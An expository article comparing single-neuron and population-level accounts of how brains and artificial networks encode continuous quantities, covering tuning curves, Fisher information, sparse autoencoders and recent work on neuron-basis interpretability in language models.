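# Population codes for continuous variables and the limits of single-feature interpretation

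## How a group of units represents a continuous quantity

A population code represents a quantity through the joint activity of many units, which can be neurons in a brain or elements of an artificial neural network. Each unit responds to a range of values that partly overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. The quantity is typically continuous, such as the angle of an edge, the direction of a reach, or the position of an animal in a room. One unit's activity usually leaves a range of possible values, which the whole group's activity can narrow to a close estimate.

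Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained artificial network arrives at its outputs, tend to describe the inside of the network as a list of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. On the usual account, each feature has its own neuron or direction, and the activity there measures how strongly the property is present. Such a list suits properties that are either present or absent, such as whether a passage is in Korean. It is less clear that it suits a date, an angle or a running count of characters, which a network may spread over many units as brains do. This matters because researchers use feature lists to monitor models and change their behaviour.

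### Tuning curves in the brain

The basic measurement behind population codes is the tuning curve, which plots a unit's average activity against the quantity it responds to. To measure a neuron's tuning curve, an experimenter presents each value many times and averages the neuron's impulse counts for that value.

Orientation in the visual cortex is the textbook example. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. Of 303 cells, 233 had what they called simple receptive fields, in which light excites the cell in one band of the visual field and inhibits it in the band alongside. Many of these cells responded best to a narrow slit of light at one orientation. Turning the slit by more than about 5 to 10 degrees usually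 weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The best orientation differed from cell to cell, with no sign that any one was more common, so the cells together covered the whole range. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) review such codes in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* and describe the standard model that grew out of this work, in which the cells have bell-shaped response curves that are identical except for where they peak and are spaced around the full cycle of orientations.

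Neurons in the motor cortex have broad tuning curves. In an experiment in the 1980s, rhesus monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight others arranged around it in three dimensions. A typical neuron fired most for one direction of reach, its preferred direction, and its rate varied with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the reach. A cosine changes almost everywhere, so nearly every reach altered the activity of nearly every such neuron, and the experimenters found no neuron that responded to just one or two neighbouring directions. The monkeys still aimed well. The experimenters estimated the direction of each reach by giving every neuron an arrow along its preferred direction, scaling the arrow by how far the neuron's rate stood above or below its baseline, and adding the arrows. The sum, which they named the population vector, pointed close to the direction of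 the reach.

Some neurons in the hippocampus represent position. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded 76 units in freely moving rats and found eight that fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing a particular way. Later researchers called such neurons place cells and long described each as having one place, which is true of most active cells in a small enclosure but not in a larger one. When Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, let rats forage in a box of 1.8 by 1.4 metres, cells in one hippocampal region averaged nearly six firing fields each, and only 14 of the 78 active cells had a single field. In a 76-centimetre cylinder, most active cells had just one. When a cell with six fields fires, the rat could be in any of six places, and averaging the best estimates from several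 such cells usually gives the wrong location. The combination of cells that fire together still identifies one place. *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* reports that decoders using whole ensembles of rodent cells are accurate to about 10 centimetres, roughly the length of the animal's body.

*Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* describes a trade-off that partly explains why brains should use many overlapping units. A unit with a very broad tuning curve responds to many values, but its response changes so slowly that neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. A unit with a very narrow curve identifies a single value with high certainty but leaves the rest of the range uncovered. Many units with staggered curves can together cover the range and still distinguish neighbouring values.

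### Four units and an angle

A small example shows how the joint reading works. Take four units with preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each responds to a stimulus at angle θ with an average of

$$f_i(\theta) = 10 + 8\cos(\theta - p_i)$$

impulses in some fixed window of time, where $p_i$ is the unit's preferred direction. The response runs from 18 at the preferred direction down to 2 at the opposite one. The design is less artificial than it looks: Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, analyse four wind-sensitive neurons in the cricket whose curves are truncated cosines with peaks 90 degrees apart.

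At 30 degrees, the four units give, on average, 16.9, 14, 3.1 and 6. Suppose an observer sees only the second unit, which peaks at 90 degrees. Its response of 14 fits a stimulus 60 degrees to either side of the peak, so the observer cannot tell 30 degrees from 150. Any one unit with a symmetrical peak has this problem. The first and third units resolve it because at 150 degrees the first falls to 3.1 and the third rises to 16.9.

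The population vector gives the angle in a single calculation. The first unit's arrow points along the positive horizontal axis and the third unit's along the negative, so the horizontal part of the sum is 16.9 − 3.1, or about 13.9. The vertical part is 14 − 6 = 8. The angle whose tangent is 8/13.9 is 30 degrees, which is correct. Opposite units cancel the constant 10 in each response.

An edge looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so a decoder for edge orientation must double the angles before adding the arrows, then halve the angle of the sum. *Sensory-memory interactions via modular structure explain errors in visual working memory* gives a formula that does this for its model of remembered orientation.

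### What each unit contributes to precision

So far the example has used average counts. Real neurons' counts vary from trial to trial, and a common model of this variation is Poisson noise, in which the variance of a count equals its mean. Given this noise, we can ask how precisely the four counts determine the angle and which units contribute to that precision.

The standard measure is Fisher information, which gauges how sharply the probabilities of the responses change when the stimulus changes a little. For one unit with Poisson noise it is the squared slope of the tuning curve divided by its height. If the units' noise is independent, their contributions add:

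$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{f_i(\theta)}$$

If an estimate based on the code is right on average, its standard error is at least $1/\sqrt{J}$. At 30 degrees the sum is as follows, with slopes in impulses per radian.

| Preferred direction | Mean response | Slope | Fisher information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16.9 | −4.0 | 0.95 | 5.4% |
| 90° | 14.0 | +6.9 | 3.43 | 19.5% |
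| 180° | 3.1 | +4.0 | 5.21 | 29.6% |
| 270° | 6.0 | −6.9 | 8.00 | 45.5% |

The total information is about 17.6 per squared radian, which gives a best possible error of 0.24 radians, or about 14 degrees. Counting for four times as long would quadruple the information and halve the error. The population vector's error here is about 16 degrees, slightly worse than the limit, because it weights noisy, active units and quiet, reliable ones alike. The size of this loss depends on the tuning. *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes*, which compares the population vector with the statistically optimal reading, reports that the vector performs best at a particular tuning-curve width, and that this width grows with background activity.

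The table's last column shows that the most active unit supplies only about a twentieth of the information, while the two least active supply three quarters. The stimulus is only 30 degrees from the most active unit's peak, where its curve is nearly flat, so a small change of angle barely changes its response. This unit is also the noisiest, because under Poisson noise a high count brings a high variance. The unit at 180 degrees has exactly the same steepness but supplies over five times the information because it fires less. Calculus shows that each of these units contributes most when the stimulus is 120 degrees from its preferred direction, where its average response has dropped to 6, as is the case for the fourth unit in the example.

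The Poisson assumption strengthens the effect, but the effect does not depend on it. If the noise had the same variance at every level of activity, each unit's contribution would depend only on its slope, and the most active unit's share would rise to an eighth. *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, a study in macaques, uses a version of the formula that divides each neuron's squared slope by its measured variability.

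Researchers in both neuroscience and interpretability tend to name a unit after whatever drives it hardest. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, warn that the phrase "preferred stimulus" encourages this habit and is an unreliable guide to what a neuron adds to a population. The slope of a tuning curve is zero at its peak, and so is the Fisher information. The unit labelled "0 degrees" therefore does nothing to separate a stimulus at 1 degree from one at 359. Interpreting units by their strongest responses misses most of what they contribute to fine distinctions.

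The label is not always wrong, though. Fisher information concerns only small differences, and a small or noisy population may not reach the precision it predicts. Butts and Goldman used a broader measure, the average reduction in uncertainty from presenting a given stimulus. For a model neuron with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to the steepest part of the curve. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak itself. A visual neuron with the average firing rate of their data set was already in that noisier regime. High activity stands out from the background even when exact counts mean little, so the peak is useful for coarse distinctions, such as whether an edge is roughly vertical, and the flanks are useful for fine ones. In the cricket's group of four, a neuron's own contribution was greatest at its peak only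 once noise reached five times the measured level, because its neighbours compensated for part of the noise. Yarrow and Seriès found that for large populations Fisher information correctly identifies the best-encoded stimulus.

### Three codes for one number

A population of units can represent a single number in several ways, and much of the disagreement over features is about which one a network uses. We can picture these geometrically by treating the activities of $n$ units at one moment as the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. As the quantity varies smoothly, the point moves along a path. A smooth path or surface like this is called a manifold.

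The simplest path is a straight line. Every unit's activity rises or falls in proportion to the quantity, so a value $s$ produces the point $\mathbf{b} + s\,\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed starting point and $\mathbf{d}$ a fixed direction. The point's position along $\mathbf{d}$ gives the value. The closest match in the brain is a neuron whose activity keeps rising with the strength of a stimulus. Yarrow and Seriès cite brightness, loudness and the pressure of touch as examples. A line suits intensities but fits angles poorly, because it would put 0 and 359 degrees at opposite ends even though they are only one degree apart.

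In a bump code, the preferred values of many units are spread along the variable's range. Any given value activates the few units tuned near it, and as the value changes, the bump of activity moves from one set of units to the next. A decoder estimates the value by finding the centre of the bump. According to *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020), Fisher information in such a code grows with the number of units and shrinks as the tuning curves widen. The paper also shows that when firing is sparse, curves narrow enough to maximise Fisher information can give large average errors, because a decoder may receive too few impulses to find the bump.

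The third option is to place the number on one or more circles. A circle of period $T$ gives the value $s$ two coordinates,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi s}{T}\right),$$

so that the point returns to its start each time $s$ grows by $T$. For an angle, a weekday or a month, one circle may be enough. A quantity that does not repeat needs several circles with different periods, much as a clock needs more than one hand. Take a number between 0 and 100 on two circles, with periods of 100 and 10. The long circle locates 37 roughly. The short one puts it seven tenths of the way round, which fits 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on, and the rough reading picks the right one.

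If each circle has an error of 14 degrees, as in the four-unit example, the error is about 4 on the long circle and about 0.4 on the short one, so the pair is ten times as precise as the long circle alone. But the long circle will be off by more than 5 about one time in five, and then the reader picks the wrong ten and makes a large error. Counting for four times as long halves the error on both circles and cuts these large errors to about one in a hundred. *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* finds the same trade-off in simulated populations. Units with several peaks tend to carry more Fisher information than units with one, but they need more time before gross errors disappear.

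Bumps and circles shade into one another. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that two units with sinusoidal tuning curves 90 degrees apart trace a perfect circle. The four units above also trace one, as their responses show when written together:

$$\mathbf{f}(\theta) = (10,10,10,10) + 8\cos\theta\,(1,0,-1,0) + 8\sin\theta\,(0,1,0,-1)$$

For every angle, the point stays in the plane spanned by the last two vectors. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because one number specifies a position on it, and an embedding dimension of two, because it takes a plane to contain it. The activity of the same four units can therefore be described as both a very broad bump and a circle. If the tuning curves become narrower, the path bends out of the plane, and Kriegeskorte and Wei show that it then takes more dimensions to account for most of its variation. For the line, a single direction accounts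 for all of the variation.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The same geometry applies to artificial networks. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations, and the space of all such lists is the layer's activation space. Most current language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Part of what each layer adds is computed by a block of ordinary artificial neurons called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

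Those neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction and represent more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

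Three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, show how features interfere when they outnumber the dimensions. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, measuring along the other two directions gives −0.5 each. Discarding negative values leaves only the first feature's correct reading. When two features are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. The scheme works as long as few features are active at a time. This condition, called sparsity, is plausible for language because most of the things a text could be about are absent from any given sentence.

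The broader linear representation hypothesis is that activations are sparse sums of directions, each representing one concept. Bricken and colleagues count the older finding of "vector arithmetic" among the evidence for it. In models that represent words as vectors, adding and subtracting these vectors can lead from one word to a meaningfully related one. If the hypothesis is true, the main task in interpreting a model is to find the directions.

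A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network under study from a large dictionary of directions, or atoms, while using only a few of them at a time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the autoencoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for every atom:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

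Here $W_e$ is a learned table of weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so an atom is either off or on to some positive degree. The autoencoder then adds up the atoms $\mathbf{d}_i$, each of length 1, in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, the offsets and the atoms to make the following loss small on average:

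$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The atoms' length is fixed at 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and enormous atoms. No term in the loss measures meaning, but researchers hope that the sparse description with the lowest loss will also be the one that a person can understand.

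Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Its atoms were much easier to interpret than the neurons. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because they were concerned that a stronger one might extract features the model itself cannot access. They also looked for a simple numerical measure of a dictionary's quality but did not find a satisfactory one.

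Dictionaries have been judged partly by whether a person can describe the inputs that strongly activate each atom. These inputs correspond to the peak of a neuron's tuning curve. The comparison with neurons is limited because a trained network, unlike a brain, gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so Poisson noise does not limit its precision. Interference from other features has some of the same effects as noise. Even so, an atom's activation near its maximum, like a neuron's, hardly changes when the quantity changes a little, so later layers that must separate neighbouring values have to rely on atoms further from their peaks.

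An interpreter who applied the method of lists to the four units would correctly label them "0 degrees", "90 degrees", "180 degrees" and "270 degrees", after the stimulus that drives each one hardest. For a stimulus at 30 degrees, the interpreter would report a strong "0 degrees" and a fairly strong "90 degrees", and would probably overlook the two quiet units, which supply most of the precision. The list also omits that all four units respond to one variable, that when one unit's response rises, the opposite unit's falls by the same amount, and that every possible response of the group lies on a single circle.

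The question is whether a list of separately described features can account for a quantity that many units carry jointly. A defender of lists can argue that nothing is lost, because the entries and their activations still fix the point in activation space, and anyone who wants the angle can compute it. A critic would answer that an explanation should include the rule for computing the angle, which no entry contains. Bricken and colleagues left room for both positions. They became more confident in some version of superposition and of the linear representation hypothesis, but they also allowed that some features might be manifolds of more than one dimension, a few of which might have no unique description as a finite set of single directions.

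## The case for single directions and neurons as the units of interpretation

The case for interpreting a network one neuron or direction at a time is stronger than the four-unit example suggests. Neuroscientists were arguing that people could understand the brain one cell at a time long before anyone tried to interpret a language model.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In *Single units and sensation* (1972), the vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed five speculative "dogmas" about how neurons give rise to perception. The first, as quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that a description of what single nerve cells transmit to one another, and of how they respond, is "complete enough" for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Barlow reasoned that nothing else in the brain monitors this activity, so it must be enough to explain behaviour.

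Barlow's other dogmas concern what the cells stand for. He proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. He also proposed that development and experience match neurons to patterns that recur in the world. In his account, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names, and rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its pattern is present.

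This last dogma fits continuous quantities poorly. An intermediate response on a tuning curve means that the stimulus lies some way from the peak, whereas Barlow would interpret it as meaning that the neuron's pattern is probably, but not certainly, present.

Barlow's doctrine was always that a small group of cells represents each object, and that a scientist could understand those cells one by one. Sejnowski (2021), in *Horace Barlow*, recalls that Barlow argued against "pontifical cells", which would each stand for a whole object, and proposed a population of "cardinal cells", each representing a combination of the object's features.

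*Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) explains why a brain might use a sparse code by comparing it with the alternatives. For example, with 100 units that are each either on or off, a code that gives every state of the world its own unit can represent 100 states. If half the units are on at a time, the code can represent about 10²⁹ states, far more than any animal will ever encounter. With five units on at a time, it can still represent about 75 million.

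The sparse code also makes learning easier. Two random sets of 50 units share 25 on average, so anything the brain learns about one state disturbs its response to the other. Two random sets of five share no units about three-quarters of the time. Földiák adds that a single layer of connections can learn many more associations from sparse patterns than from dense ones.

Sparseness alone does not give the units meanings. A code that assigned five random units to each item would be just as sparse, but Földiák points out that it would only let a reader recognise the item. If each unit stands for a property, the units that two items share show how the items are alike, and the code can usefully describe a new item the first time it appears. Földiák considers what the units stand for much more significant than how many are active.

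Barlow later had doubts about the extreme form of his view. In *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, Husbands asked him in 2006 how well the 1972 paper had held up, and Barlow answered "reasonably well". But he thought he had probably held on too long to the related idea that the brain removes redundancy from its signals, which he called a kind of extreme version of sparse coding. Recordings from awake monkeys had shown that neurons in one visual area fire much more than this idea implied.

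### What a list of features offers

Interpretability researchers have replaced Barlow's cells with directions in activation space, but much of his argument still applies. They have also added practical reasons for working with lists of directions.

One advantage of studying single features is that researchers can discover properties they weren't looking for. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents the year can collect texts with labelled dates and train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the year from the activations. But the probe can only find what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so a researcher can look through its dictionary of features and find properties nobody had in mind. This matters for safety because the worrying behaviour may be one that no one anticipated.

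A list of atoms also suits automated interpretation. Bricken and colleagues had a language model write a description of each atom from the texts that activated it, then predict the atom's activity on other text from the description alone. Because the procedure handles one atom at a time, it can be repeated for any number of them. The search for a curved surface seems harder to automate when nobody knows which quantity the surface represents or which units to group.

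A list of units also gives researchers the parts for a circuit, an account of which units drive which others to produce an output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits among ordinary MLP neurons and found them as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder atoms. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. In a task with several reasoning steps, small sets of neurons encoded particular steps, and changing their activity changed the answer.

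Then there is the argument from completeness, which bears directly on continuous quantities. In many current language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ to get its activation, and adds one fixed vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ to the stream in proportion:

$$a_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

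The first factor works as a gate. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the neuron contributes little unless the gate is open. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add or subtract its vector.

The second equation is exact. Suppose a dozen neurons respond to different stretches of the twentieth century. Their activations and output vectors determine everything that this layer passes on about the year. This is an algebraic form of Barlow's first dogma, and on this view a single "year" variable would only summarise the activity of those neurons. The argument is a little weaker for a sparse autoencoder, because its atoms reconstruct the activations only approximately and the remainder may contain something important.

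Holders of this view can also drop the requirement that every feature be a single direction. A July 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, distinguishes that requirement from mathematical linearity, which means roughly that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity scales its vector. The team cares mainly about linearity. It expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but it would have to start again if representations are not linear in this sense. On this account, a list of features can still describe the model, with a circle for the days of the week as one two-dimensional feature.

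### The return to neurons in 2026

Most of this work used learned directions because individual neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their one-layer language model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

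*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to read back. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that nothing reads that combination. He also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

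Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He thinks most neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures have grown outwards from one meaning. One began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata says the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

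In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest.

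Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Where the neuron was highly active, replacing its real activity with activity predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

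In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron that fires on seemingly unrelated inputs can still have a consistent effect on the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

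Their third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually means changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be distributed across neurons and still be interpretable, much as Barlow imagined for his cardinal cells.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applies neurons to practical tasks without training a dictionary. Neurons chosen for what they detect and what they add generally picked out harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

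These studies only come close to addressing continuous quantities. Cammarata's example of a family of neurons uses categories. A network with little capacity has one neuron for cars, and a larger version has many neurons for particular kinds of car. A neuron for curved edges might divide in the same way into neurons for particular orientations, like the curve detectors already found in InceptionV1. Each of these would be clean by Cammarata's standard, and a model with more capacity would have more of them. Shone and Dunlap also found a family of neurons, but it was for a single fact rather than a quantity with neighbouring values.

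Tigges and colleagues address groups of neurons most directly. They write that one way the neuron view could have failed is if individual neurons rarely had identifiable roles. The meaningful units would then have been "clusters of neurons, or directions and manifolds in activation space". They found identifiable roles and took this as evidence for the neuron view. But a neuron can have an identifiable role and also belong to a meaningful cluster, as the neuron tuned to 90 degrees does in the four-unit example.

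### How many neurons a token needs

In an early reply to the Goodfire work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from and proposed testing gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Földiák had similarly warned that because an experimenter can show a brain cell only so many stimuli, a cell that looks narrowly tuned may also respond to something untested. An account of neurons that holds only for ordinary text would be less reliable in unusual situations, where safety researchers most need it.

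*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a more quantitative reply that extended the sparsity measurement from one model to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the damage at Goodfire's 2.9%, rather than fixing the share of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts and run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

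| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3 the share dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to about 1.3 million.

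The Goodfire figure also understates the proportion of active neurons kept, because it covers only the experts that the model selects for each token and leaves intact a shared expert that is always on. Counting the shared expert raises the proportion from about 8% to about 18%, although inneratom-ai found that 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts. The study did not include that check for Goodfire's model, where the assignment depends much less on what the token is.

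This result is compatible with neurons having clear meanings, because a larger model knows more and may use more such neurons for each token. But it counts against the hope that a list of active neurons is short enough to serve as an explanation, since nobody can read 286,000 entries for one token. Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 100 neurons is consistent with these numbers because it accounts for one behaviour, whereas inneratom-ai's count covers everything the model predicts. The list can be short for one behaviour, but someone has to choose that behaviour, which weakens the argument from discovery.

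### One meaning and the whole quantity

Much of this argument conflates whether a unit has one meaning with whether it carries the whole quantity by itself. One unit can easily do both for a property that is either present or absent, but it often does only one when the quantity is continuous.

The confusion is older than language models. Neuroscientists used the name "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person or thing. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a definition by Bowers on which a unit codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and has an output that can be interpreted on its own. A unit can meet this definition even if a thousand other units code for the same thing.

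The issue became pressing when researchers found human neurons that respond to different pictures of one celebrity, and even to the written name. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) recounts why the discoverers would not call these neurons grandmother cells, and treats them as part of a sparse code. A commentary on Barwich's article objected that this is a contradiction because, by definition, one cannot assign meaning to a single neuron in a population code.

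That definition would exclude the standard examples. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to edges near the vertical has a clear meaning, even though it takes many such neurons to distinguish an orientation of 3 degrees from one of 5. A code is a population code if reading the quantity takes several units, however clearly we can describe each one.

The four units with cosine tuning curves show how both sides can be right about the same network. Suppose they are MLP neurons with output vectors $\mathbf{w}_1$ to $\mathbf{w}_4$. Together they add

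$$10(\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2+\mathbf{w}_3+\mathbf{w}_4) + 8\cos\theta\,(\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_3) + 8\sin\theta\,(\mathbf{w}_2-\mathbf{w}_4)$$

to the residual stream. Unless the two difference vectors happen to line up, this traces an ellipse as the angle changes. Every neuron has one meaning, the list is complete, and what later layers receive is a closed curve. Evidence that MLP neurons are clean therefore leaves the shape of representations in the residual stream open. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, separates the two places for a different reason. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons.

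In the same example, a sparsity test can miss a change in the encoded angle. At 30 degrees the four neurons' activities are 16.9, 14, 3.1 and 6. If we keep the two strongest and set the others to zero, the remaining labels, "0 degrees" and "90 degrees", are still correct, but the population vector now points to about 40 degrees. A new decoder could learn to recover the right angle from the two remaining activities, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and would compute the wrong angle.

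Such an error might barely change the average loss, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on the exact value of a date or a count. A rise of 2.9% could mean slight damage everywhere, or it could mean that one token in a hundred took an extra loss of 2.9 times the average and the rest took none. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and this may well hold for most of what a language model does. It may not hold for continuous quantities, because the weaker responses on the flanks of the tuning curves also help determine the value.

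Switching off single neurons can be similarly misleading. If 36 neurons with overlapping curves cover the circle, removing one may barely change the estimate because its neighbours still respond to the same angles. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the neuron does not matter, or that the model does not use the angle. A better experiment would vary the quantity in small steps, record every neuron that responds to it, and compare how well the value can be read from the best single neuron and from the group. It would then change the group's activity all at once, from the pattern for one value to the pattern for another, and check whether the model behaves as though the quantity had changed.

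## The case for curves and surfaces as the units of interpretation

When an experiment changes a group's activity all at once, the group is the thing to explain. Many neuroscientists now take this approach, studying the shape of the curve or surface that a population's joint activity traces as well as the behaviour of single cells. Some interpretability researchers want to describe artificial networks in the same terms.

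### The population doctrine

Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, define the population doctrine as the belief that the fundamental unit of computation is the population, not the neuron. They trace the idea to the 1940s, when Donald Hebb proposed that the brain works through "cell assemblies", groups of cells that act together. The doctrine's shared set of methods is new, and these methods begin by treating the activity of all recorded cells as one point in activation space. On this view, a recording of a hundred neurons is a partial picture of one object, whereas Barlow would have described each neuron separately.

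One argument for curves and surfaces is that many cells are hard to describe simply. Eichenbaum (2018), in *Barlow versus Hebb*, asks when neuroscientists should abandon the idea of feature detectors and adopt cell assemblies, and points to mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to combinations of several variables. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus respond this way, and their responses also depend on the task. A cell-by-cell description would therefore be long, and might have to change with each task.

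Measuring a whole population of neurons can also reveal facts that researchers would be unlikely to look for in single cells. Ebitz and Hayden describe work on the inferotemporal cortex, where the direction of the population's activity vector identifies the object in view and the vector's length predicts how well the object will be remembered. The length depends on the activity of all the cells, including those that prefer other objects, and Ebitz and Hayden doubt that anyone studying neurons one at a time would have combined their activity.

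The same review warns that although researchers can decode the value of an option from many brain regions, this does not show that those regions exist to represent value for other regions to use. The signal may be a by-product of making choices. This warning applies equally to language models.

### A ring and a torus

The best evidence for the doctrine comes from cells that represent an animal's heading and position. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a particular way. Theorists proposed decades ago that the joint activity of these cells stays on a ring, with one point for each heading. Researchers later tested this in mice by recording from a nucleus of the thalamus while the animals foraged and slept. They kept every thalamic cell they recorded, whether or not it looked tuned to heading. Three of the mice yielded 37, 10 and 22 cells. The cells' joint activity in each window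 of about a tenth of a second gave one point in activation space.

The researchers used persistent homology to find the shape of this cloud of points. This method puts a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls overlap, they merge into larger shapes, and holes open and close. Holes due to noise tend to close quickly, so a hole that survives a wide range of ball sizes probably reflects the shape of the data. The waking data had one such hole, as a ring does. The researchers then fitted a closed curve through the cloud, marked off equal lengths along it, and assigned each moment's activity to the nearest point on the curve.

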